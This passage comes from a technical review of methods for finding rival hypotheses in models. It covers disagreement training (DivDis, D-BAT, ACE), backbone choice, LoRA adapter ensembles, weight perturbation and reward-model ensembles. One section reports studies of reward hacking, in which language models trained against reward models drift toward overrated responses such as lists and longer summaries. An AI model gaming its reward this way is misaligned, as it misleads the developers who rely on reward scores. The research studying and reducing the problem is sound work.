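| ResNet-50, robust | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, supervised | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

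(Office-Home scores are average accuracy and Waterbirds scores are worst-group accuracy.)

No model is best on both datasets. On Office-Home, the supervised ViT is the most accurate with both methods, by 17 points for D-BAT and 15 for DivDis. On Waterbirds, the supervised ResNet-50 is the most accurate, by 11 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. The supervised ViT with DivDis scores only 22.7% on Waterbirds, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 20 Waterbirds combinations with a disagreement objective, only four score above guessing.

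On Office-Home, most of the variation between pretrained models appears before the heads are trained to disagree. Scores from ordinary training range from 5.1% to 75.9%, while D-BAT never changes a score by more than 6.1 points. DivDis does worse than ordinary training for seven of the ten pretrained models, and by 45 points for DINO. These results are much more informative about which features transfer from clip art to photographs than about rival hypotheses.

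On Waterbirds, ordinary training gives similar scores for the MoCo-v2 ResNet (35.6%), the supervised ViT (33.1%) and the supervised ResNet (30.1%), so all three initially follow the background on many birds. The second D-BAT model scores 36.1% with the MoCo-v2 ResNet, 57.2% with the supervised ViT and 67.7% with the supervised ResNet. The pretrained weights evidently determine what the second model learns instead of the background, and the first model's score does not predict this.

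Architecture can't explain all of these differences. Five of the networks are ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were pretrained on the same photographs, and their DivDis scores on Waterbirds range from 20.4% to 70.5%. ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict the scores either. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but scored 12 points below the supervised ResNet with D-BAT and 32 points below it with DivDis. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicted the results of last-layer retraining better, but their new head had balanced labels. A backbone can contain a readable bird feature without DivDis or D-BAT finding it.

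Some of the gaps may come from the training recipe. Benoit and colleagues tuned the weight of the disagreement term for each pretrained model but used one optimizer and one learning rate throughout, and a rate that suits supervised weights may suit SwAV weights badly. Consistent with this, the SwAV ResNet reached only 20.6% on Office-Home with ordinary training, against 58.3% for the supervised one. Several results also vary a lot between runs. The MoCo-v2 score of 49.4% has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and the SwAV score of 20.4% has one of 16.9. The supervised ResNet-50 scored 81.3% with DivDis in the agreement-score experiment but 70.5% here, possibly because the data versions or settings differed. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the order of any two models ranked next to each other.

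### Frozen or fine-tuned

The study's appendix does not state whether training changed the backbones, but its details suggest that it did. It describes a ResNet-50 either trained from scratch or initialized with ImageNet weights. Benoit and colleagues also ran the published code of both methods, and neither method freezes its backbone in that code.

The study is indirect evidence about frozen backbones, because training could change all of the weights. Even so, the starting weights had a large effect. The features of a frozen backbone can't change during training, so they probably matter at least as much, but Benoit and colleagues did not measure this.

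### More hypotheses do not make up for a worse backbone

If a backbone makes the intended rule hard to find, training more hypotheses might still find it. To test this, Benoit and colleagues took the second-best backbone for each method and dataset and increased the number of hypotheses from two to five.

| Best hypothesis among | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT, supervised ViT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
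| Waterbirds, DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, supervised ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The best score stayed flat or fell slightly, and none of the gaps to the best starting point closed. D-BAT's best score can't fall, because the method keeps its earlier models when it adds a new one. Its third, fourth and fifth models on Waterbirds scored about 45%, worse than the second. They disagreed with the earlier models but came no closer to classifying by the bird.

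On Waterbirds with a supervised ResNet-50, DivDis's best head lost accuracy as the number of heads rose toward 64. A preliminary check by Benoit and colleagues suggests that training no longer reduces the disagreement term properly beyond about eight heads, because the term is an average over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads add almost nothing to the average. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the worst pair instead of the average.

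They also suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture or a different kind of pretraining. Frozen backbones suit this well, because heads on stored features take little compute to train. An ensemble of heads on a supervised ResNet, a supervised ViT and an MAE network would combine three different sets of inductive biases. The Waterbirds table suggests that this would add more than another 20 heads on any one of these networks.

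### Changing only the unlabeled images can reverse the ranking

The best backbone also depends on the disagreement data. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass at noon and camels on sand at dusk, so a classifier could use the animal, the ground or the brightness. The unlabeled disagreement photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass, half of each at noon and half at dusk. On these, a classifier that uses the ground is always wrong, and one that uses the brightness is right half the time.

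Suppose one backbone encodes the ground most strongly. Its first head follows the ground, and D-BAT pushes the second head to contradict the first on every unlabeled photograph. Because the ground always conflicts with the animal in these photographs, the second head learns the animal rule. If another backbone encodes brightness most strongly, its first head follows brightness. Contradicting that head on every photograph is not the same as recognizing the animal, so D-BAT does not favor the animal rule. The second backbone would have the advantage if brightness always conflicted with the animal in the unlabeled photographs and the ground varied freely.

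Benoit and colleagues deliberately created this situation with CIFAR-10. They took two labelings from the project by Atanov and co-workers, one easier for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, to learn than the true labels, and the other easier for a ResNet-18. Both labelings matched the true labels on the roughly 12,000 training images, so ordinary training would lead each network to learn the labeling that suited it. The unlabeled set had about 24,000 images and came in two versions. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy on new images chosen in the same way as the unlabeled ones.

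| Unlabeled images | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth always contradicts the MLP's labeling and is unrelated to the ResNet's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Truth always contradicts the ResNet's labeling and is unrelated to the MLP's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The two rows use the same training images, labels and method, and differ only in the unlabeled images. That change makes the MLP either 32 points better than the ResNet or 22 points worse. When Benoit and colleagues blended one version of the unlabeled images into the other, the advantage in accuracy shifted steadily from one network to the other. A vision transformer paired with a ResNet-18 also showed a smaller reversal (76.4% against 58.1%, then 68.1% against 79.0%).

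They call this construction a white-box attack because they used each network's known tendencies to pick images that would defeat it. Ordinary unlabeled data is unlikely to match one network's weakness so closely. The experiment also varied architecture, not pretraining, and covered only D-BAT. Still, it shows that a ranking of backbones from one dataset may not carry over to another, even with the same training images.

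The effect is milder on less contrived data. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, both methods lost up to 30 points of accuracy when the spurious ratio of the unlabeled images moved away from the value that suits each method's loss, and retuning the weight of the disagreement term did not restore it. On celebrity photographs where gender predicts hair color, D-BAT's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 82.8% when the ratio went from 0 to 0.5, while that of a sequential version of DivDis rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. These are average accuracies, which can hide larger changes in the smaller groups.

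### Random changes to pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and checked how often the perturbed model was better at some task. Their experiments measure how many different functions lie close to a pretrained network, but they do not test heads on fixed features, because no weights were frozen.

Their first measure is *solution density*, the probability that a random change $\epsilon$ to the weights $\theta$ raises the task score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

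$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\,\big].$$

One experiment used the same noise level, $\sigma = 0.005$, to perturb Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, none of the 500 perturbed copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original, while 64% of the copies of the largest did. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

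The 64% could mostly mean that large models tolerate noise, since a perturbation that only changed a few answers at random would match or beat the original score about half the time. The stronger evidence is that density also rose with model size when the required gain was larger, such as 5%.

The second measure, *spectral discordance*, shows whether the same perturbations help on every task. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on each of $M = 7$ tasks, which covered math, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order and classifying chemical reactions. With $C_{jk}$ as the correlation between the rankings on tasks $j$ and $k$, the discordance is

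$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} C_{jk}.$$

Discordance is 0 if every task ranks the perturbations in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbed copies are specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others.

Noise could also produce part of this trend. In a small model, a random change may hurt performance on all seven tasks, so a badly damaged copy ranks low on every one and the rankings correlate. In a large model, where the changes do less damage, chance errors in scoring would matter more and push the discordance toward 1 even if no copy were a specialist.

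Selecting copies on one set of questions improves scores on another, though, so some of the differences between copies are real. Gan and Isola tested 5,000 perturbed copies on 200 training examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.0% to 58.4%, compared with 35.3% for a standard reinforcement learning method that used equal training compute but answered each question only once. Evolution strategies, which improve the weights over many rounds of random changes, reached 61.9% with 50 votes.

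Part of the gain comes from answer formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the same model's GSM8K results and found that 12.3% of the test questions went from a wrong answer to a right one. For another 19.0%, the original model had already solved the problem but written the answer in a form that the strict checker rejected. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore formatting fixes. Gan and Isola found the same pattern in a reinforcement learning baseline and point out that "thickets", their name for these dense neighborhoods of good solutions, can consist of formats or styles as well as ways of reasoning.

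### Specialists are not rival hypotheses

Task specialists are limited evidence for this question. Rival hypotheses fit the same training data, whereas Gan and Isola's discordance compares scores on different tasks, each with its own correct answers. A perturbation can raise the chemistry score and lower the math score even if the chemistry examples fit only one rule. Two perturbed copies could also score very differently across tasks and still resolve every ambiguous example the same way.

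The gains from voting are slightly stronger evidence of different hypotheses, because they require the 50 chosen copies to make different mistakes on the same questions. But scattered mistakes are enough to explain such gains, as with SED's averaged predictions on ImageNet. A direct test would be to perturb a model, keep only the copies that fit every training label of an underspecified task, and count how many different patterns of answers they give on the ambiguous inputs.

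In Gan and Isola's study, the experiment closest to this question uses a toy model. They trained a small network to predict the next value of a one-dimensional signal from the values just before it, then let it extend a signal step by step. Several continuations often fit the same short stretch of signal, much as two rules fit a cow on grass. They made 1,000 perturbed copies of the network and compared how each continued a straight line, under each of three kinds of pretraining.

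| Pretraining | Continuations near the trained weights |
|---|---|
| None | Noise of the same size hardly changes the output |
| Straight lines only | Almost all the same, and nearly perfect for a straight line |
| Lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves, square waves and other shapes | Many different shapes, some of them close to the correct line |

With more noise, the untrained network's outputs varied, but none was a good continuation. The network pretrained only on lines already continued lines correctly, and small random changes to it produced very little else that was useful. Such changes produced many different, sensible functions only when the pretraining was varied.

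If the same holds for classifiers, a backbone pretrained on varied data should give its heads more rival hypotheses than one pretrained on narrow data. Benoit and colleagues' results don't test this, since all their pretrained networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs and differed only in training method. Gan and Isola also leave open whether variety in the training data produces thickets in large language models.

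## Low-rank adapters as members of an ensemble

Giving each member its own pretrained network changes the features its head receives, but every extra network takes up as much memory as the first. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) on one shared frozen network also change the features but need far less storage.

A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. With LoRA, the same layer in member $m$ multiplies by

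$$W_m = W + \alpha B_m A_m,$$

where $W$ stays fixed, $\alpha$ is a constant, and training changes only $A_m$ and $B_m$. If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $A_m$ is $r \times k$ and $B_m$ is $d \times r$, where the rank $r$ is small. $A_m$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B_m$ adds each of them to the layer's output along its own direction.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices hold $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. At rank 256 the share is 12.5%. The share across a whole network can be much smaller, because many matrices get no adapter. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) attached rank-8 adapters to two matrices in each attention layer of LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights. Each member had about 6 million weights of its own and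 took up 30 megabytes on disk, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model.

Low-rank adapters mostly save storage. Heads on a frozen backbone can train on stored features, but an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. Each ensemble member then needs its own pass through most of the network during both training and inference, so five members take roughly five times the compute of one.

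### What an adapter can change that a head cannot

When the backbone's output is (animal, background), with no trace of the cows' ear tags, no head can compute the tag rule. But an earlier layer may still register the tag. Let the input of the last backbone layer be $h = (\text{animal}, \text{background}, \text{tag})$, and let $W$ simply drop the third number:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

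This rank-1 adapter has five weights and, with $\alpha = 1$, turns the output into (tag, background). The head $(1, 0)$, which computed the animal rule on the original features, now computes the tag rule, so two members with identical heads can follow different rules.

Adapters make more hypotheses expressible than heads alone do, and some of the new ones are new shortcuts. The tag is one of them.

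LoRA training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and take $\alpha = 1$ and plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$. Since $B$ is zero, the first step leaves $A$ unchanged and sets $B = -\eta\, G A^{\top}$. The layer's weights become

$$W_m = W - \eta\, G\, A_m^{\top} A_m .$$

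If the members see the same examples, $G$ is the same for all of them. Their first updates differ only through $A_m^{\top} A_m$, which keeps the part of the update along $r$ random input directions. So the members all start learning the same thing, each from a different random projection of the layer's inputs. Their paths can then separate because the loss is not convex in $A$ and $B$. This can't happen with linear heads on frozen features, whose loss is convex.

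### Adapter ensembles for question answering

Wang and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained each adapter separately for 20 passes over the data and averaged the members' probabilities. For comparison, they trained ensembles of last layers on the frozen model, also from different seeds. The table includes the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model with no calibration error is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%.

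| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, last layers | Calibration error, adapters | Calibration error, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 48% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC, easy | 2,249 | 86% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC, challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 46% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
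| MMLU, science and engineering | 411 | 41% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The adapters were more accurate on every set, by 9 to 37 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear head may not be expressive enough to adapt the model to these tasks. The adapters were worse calibrated on four of the six sets, mostly those with few training questions. Six million weights can easily memorize 400 questions, and a model that has memorized its training answers tends to be overconfident on new questions. The MMLU questions are also harder, so the size of the training set may not be the only cause.

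The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Wang and colleagues drew smaller ensembles from a pool of 20 members and found that each added member helped less than the one before. Leaving dropout on at prediction time, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that one adapter gives varied predictions, helped only slightly.

A strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions could remove the gain from averaging, as could stopping training after one to three passes over the data. Both regularizers keep every member close to the pretrained model. Very strong weight decay on $B$ reduced the gain less, and it prevented the extreme overconfidence that averaging alone did not.

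Wang and colleagues also tested what made the members differ by varying only the starting values of $A$, only the order of the training data, or neither on CommonsenseQA. Either source of randomness was enough for a useful ensemble, but the data order contributed more. This fits the first training step described above, where a new starting value changes only which part of the gradient a member uses, while a different batch changes the gradient itself.

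### Better calibration is not a new hypothesis

An ensemble can become better calibrated even if all its members follow the same rule. Suppose five members are given an image of a cow on sand and assign "camel" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. The average is 0.80, so the ensemble is less confident in the wrong answer than the first member. But all five members classify by the ground, so picking the best one would not correct the mistake.

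Suppose that two members are nearly certain, one of "camel" and the other of "cow". Their average is close to 50/50, which avoids a confident mistake, and one member is right. Two members that were both unsure would have a similar average, so these ensembles are easier to tell apart by their members' separate answers on ambiguous inputs than by a calibration score.

One result from Wang and colleagues looks more like the first case. After fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA, the models lost accuracy on MMLU as training continued. The ensemble was better calibrated on MMLU than a single adapter, but it still lost accuracy. Averaging made the predictions less confident but did not recover the knowledge the members had lost.

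### Making the members differ on purpose

Wang and colleagues relied on random differences between members. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) tried to increase these differences in *POETS* because their application requires exploration. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to propose proteins, molecules, quantum circuits, solutions to math problems and computer programs. Each proposal comes from one randomly chosen member, so differences between members help the ensemble cover more of the possible answers.

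The ensemble members in Menet and colleagues' work are adapters only in a narrow sense, because the low-rank matrices sit on the final readout layer. Member $i$ computes $Wx + B_iA_ix$ from the shared features $x$, so it is a linear head whose difference from $W$ has low rank, and it can't use a feature that the other members lack. Menet and colleagues also train the shared backbone, as DivDis does. The extra members add little computation because the backbone runs only once per pass. With the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, 16 members added 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to the peak memory of a single model.

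To give the members different data, Menet and colleagues resample it. For each generated answer, every member draws a random whole number with an average of 1 and counts the answer that many times. A member therefore ignores about 37% of the answers and counts about 26% of them at least twice. They measured the differences between $n$ members $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ with a normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence,

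$$\frac{1}{n \log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{avg}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the members' probabilities. It is 0 when all members are identical and 1 when no answer is likely under more than one member.

Resampling and raising the rank from 16 to 256 each increased the divergence, and ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best results. The adapters needed a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the backbone. In the best runs, the divergence came close to 1 after 5% of the training budget and then fell slowly. Performance improved little with more than eight members.

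A divergence near 1 is easy to reach with long answers, so it does not necessarily mean that the members represent rival hypotheses. Each $\pi_i$ is a probability for a complete response. If two members differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.02 per word, the difference adds up to 10 over 500 words, while each term in the sum above is at most $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ for 16 members. Two members could therefore score close to the maximum by wording the same solution differently. The members' later convergence suits a search for one best answer, but someone looking for rival rules would want them to stay different.

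The coding experiment comes closer to an underspecified task, because many programs can pass the public tests for the wrong reason. Menet and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the public tests, which averaged 2.65 per problem, then checked them on about 37 private ones. A single model with a fast-learning low-rank readout overfit to the public tests, while the ensemble's gains carried over to the private ones. The experiment measured the programs' accuracy, so it does not show whether any two members had learned different ways to pass.

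Their evidence on uncertainty is more direct. On three molecule-design tasks, the variance among members correlated with the squared error of the ensemble's estimate at 0.47 to 0.50. Menet and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimates could reach a correlation of at most 0.577 if the errors follow a normal distribution. The members' disagreement is therefore a good guide to how far to trust an estimate, which is a gain in calibration.

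Multiple choice learning, an older approach, changes the loss instead of the data. It scores every member on each example and trains only the one that does best:

$$\sum_i \min_m \ell_m(x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss of member $m$. Adapters can serve as the members. The loss suits data in which one input has several acceptable outputs, such as a photograph that some people caption with a list of objects and others with a mood. A single model learns a mixture of the two styles, while two members can each learn one.

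Fully correlated data has no such conflict, because each photograph has one label and both rules predict it. Once one member has learned the ground rule, the total loss is close to zero and nothing pushes another member toward the animal. Two useless members, one always answering "cow" and the other always answering "camel", would do equally well, because one of them is right on every photograph. Giving the losing members a small share of the training signal would prevent this, but the same labels would lead them to the ground rule too. Multiple choice learning could do more on data with some counterexamples, where one member might specialize in them.

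Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, run several copies of a frozen half-billion-weight model in parallel, each with its own adapters, and add a loss term that penalizes correlation between the copies' internal features. Two copies at rank 16 scored 0.481 on a benchmark of invented content in summaries, compared with 0.400 for one rank-32 adapter with about as many trainable weights. A single copy did best on most tests of factual recall. The method merges the copies' features before the output layer, so there are no separate predictions to compare or choose between. Like orthogonal heads, uncorrelated features don't guarantee different predictions.

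They explain the benefit with a formula from portfolio theory. If $P$ members make errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{P} + \rho\right).$$

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of five has 60% of the variance of a single member. At a correlation of 0.9, it still has 92%, and adding more members can't bring that below 90%. The correlation caused by a shared starting point therefore matters more than the number of adapters that fit in memory.

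### Members that separate late differ less

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how shared training affects disagreement. It defines the *spread* of an ensemble as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their combined prediction. The combined prediction is found by averaging the members' log probabilities, then converting back to probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible next letters and two members give the right one probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined prediction gives it a probability of 0.5. The average loss is 0.92 and the combined loss is 0.69, so the spread is 0.22 after rounding. The spread would be zero if both members gave the same probabilities.

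For the main experiment, they trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, with 0.8 to 170 million weights. They paused training after $b$ bytes of text per weight, then continued to a total of $T = 200$. Two continuations from the same point saw the same remaining data in different orders. The baseline was a pair of models trained separately from the start, with different starting weights and data orders. The share of the baseline's spread that the branched pairs lost followed a power law:

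$$\text{share lost} \approx 0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Models that branch halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread. Models that branch with a tenth of training left would lose about 82%, although this is an extrapolation, since the latest branch that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained was at 62.5% of the run. The formula fails at the end of training, because at $b = T$ it leaves 14% of the spread, while two models that never separated have none.

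They then compared the latest full-weight branches with adapters. They took the same partly trained model, at $b = 125$, froze its weights, and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. The table shows each pair's spread as a share of the baseline's.

| Model size | Full branch, $b = 25$ | Full branch, $b = 125$ | Adapters, rank 8 | Adapters, rank half the layer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
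| 2.7 million weights | 65.9% | 24.7% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 21 million weights | 68.7% | 30.7% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| 170 million weights | 68.8% | 38.3% | 10.2% | 17.9% |

The adapter pairs had less than half the spread of full branches from the same point, even at the highest rank. Raising the rank increased the spread in the largest model but slightly reduced it in the smallest, so Menet and colleagues' finding that rank adds diversity may depend on the setting. The adapters were also less accurate. Even the combined prediction of two adapters had a higher loss than a single model with all its weights trained further.

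Ravanbakhsh and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. The full branches kept their optimizer's state, while the adapters started with a fresh one and used a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model. Each result also comes from one pair. The models are much smaller than those people usually fine-tune, and the adapters continued the original training task instead of learning a new one with ambiguous labels.

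Spread is also an average over ordinary text, so two classifiers that follow different rules can have a small spread if they disagree on only one input in 1,000. A low spread suggests fewer distinct hypotheses among adapters but doesn't rule them out. Gan and Isola's perturbed copies all came from one pretrained model and still differed in which tasks they did well.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained late branches with a bonus for differing from the original run's predictions, but this did not make up for the shared training. At the strongest setting, the spread grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, although the members' own losses rose by almost as much as averaging gained. In the smallest model, the bonus brought the spread to two thirds of the level for separately trained models. The combined prediction improved only from 1.5346 to 1.5340 bits per byte, while separately trained models reached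 1.5118.

This penalty rewards disagreement on the training text, where the data already favors certain predictions, so members can disagree only by making worse predictions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about DivDis and D-BAT, which reward disagreement on separate data.

Adapters look better when the full-weight members also share a starting point. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) used image models that mark which pixels belong to a crop plant. They built one ensemble from adapters saved at several points in a single training run, and another from full weight matrices saved the same way. They report that the adapter ensemble was competitive with the full-weight one in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, and needed much less storage. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention similarly favorable results for adapters in classification,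 and note that the comparison was with fine-tuned copies of one backbone. These results are compatible with the table because both kinds of member inherit the same pretrained features. Adapters may lose little compared with full fine-tuning and still be much less diverse than models trained separately from the start.

Disagreement among heads that share layers can also be too small but still informative. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compared several heads on one network with fully separate networks, in models that predict the forces between atoms. Disagreement among the heads showed which force predictions were wrong almost as well as disagreement among the separate networks. However, it understated the size of the errors more, so it needed a larger correction factor. Training each head on its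 own non-overlapping portion of the data reduced the problem.

### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

The most relevant test of a shared origin in language models involves reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to pick its best answer. A language model trained this way can drift toward responses that the reward model overrates, which is called *reward hacking*. The training data often underspecifies the reward model, because several scoring rules can fit the same human preferences.

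Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, so these ensemble members are less restricted than adapters.

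The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different responses more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, and they tended to overrate the responses that one of them had picked.

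Two reward models can give different scores and still imply the same preferences. Standard reward training depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss and all the preferences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps scores near zero so that they could combine scores from different models.

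They then built ensembles of five reward models whose members differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed. On the summarization task, they used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of many responses. When a single reward model picked the response, a larger reward model preferred it to an ordinary response for 85.3% of prompts. Ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed raised this by 2.0 points to 87.3%, and ensembles that varied the pretraining seed raised it by 4.7 points to 90%.

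The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with a separate language model as judge. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds again did best on summarization. On a dialogue task, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant. When they used the reward models for reinforcement learning, clear reward hacking was most common with single models and least common with ensembles that had different pretraining seeds.

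An ensemble of adapters on one frozen model is like an ensemble whose members share a pretraining seed, but it has fewer trainable weights. It may still do better than an ensemble of heads. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear-head ensembles.

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in about 50% of responses from policies trained against three of the five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and from the policy trained against the average of all five. In the summarization task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data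 were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the models in an ensemble can make the same extrapolation errors far from their training data. Averaging their scores does not expose such errors, because the models all overrate the same responses.

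## Competing hypotheses in the fine-tuning of language models

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models differed because of their random seeds, and varying only the seed mainly improved the calibration of Wang and colleagues' adapter ensembles. Disagreement training should go further and produce a member that follows a different rule. In a classifier, the evidence for this is that the member correctly labels a group of inputs that an ordinary model gets wrong. Rescaling the ordinary model's confidence could not do this, because it does not change which label the model ranks first.

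### DivDis on sentence pairs

The clearest test on text is MultiNLI, where a classifier decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In this dataset, negation words predict contradictions. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on only the training pairs that fit this pattern and, as on Waterbirds, used the validation set as disagreement data. They compared DivDis with Group DRO and with JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong.

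| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 53.2% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 80.0% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 79.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis without its third loss term | 80.3% | 67.6% |
| DivDis | 79.9% | 71.5% |

DivDis, JTT and Group DRO have nearly the same average accuracy, but DivDis is more than 30 points better on the worst group. Better calibration could not cause a gap like that in a single head, so at least one DivDis head follows a rule that depends much less on negation. The third term adds 3.9 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

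As on Waterbirds, the competing methods did not use the unlabeled data. Lee and colleagues did not report an independent ensemble or a frozen backbone on this dataset. The task is only partly ambiguous, because negation can separate contradictions from the other two classes but not entailment from neutral pairs. Every hypothesis that fits the training data therefore has to use the rest of the sentences too, so the two heads can differ in only part of their rule.

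Lee and colleagues also needed a larger mutual information weight for text, using 1,000 on MultiNLI compared with 10 on the fully correlated image datasets.

### ACE: disagreeing only on selected inputs

DivDis and D-BAT each work best when the two rules conflict on a particular share of the unlabeled data. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that dependence. The user of ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) only has to supply a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabeled inputs on which the two rules differ. For two rules, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio of Benoit and colleagues.

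Both heads learn the training labels as usual. On each unlabeled batch, ACE computes the probability that head 1 answers 0 while head 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse. It picks the $k$ inputs with the highest probability of each kind and treats those answers as if they were labels. With $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ as the two sets of selected inputs, the added loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log p_1(0\,|\,x) - \log p_2(1\,|\,x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(1\,|\,x) - \log p_2(0\,|\,x)\big].$$

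The lower bound determines $k$. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabeled inputs, so a bound of 0.5, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict, selects 16 inputs of each kind. They raised the bound from zero during training, so the heads started with few forced disagreements.

Suppose two heads have learned the cow and camel photographs and differ slightly on the mixed ones. The table gives each head's probability of "cow" and the probability of each kind of conflict.

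| Photograph | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 camel, head 2 cow | Head 1 cow, head 2 camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Cow on sand | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Camel on grass | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Camel on sand | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

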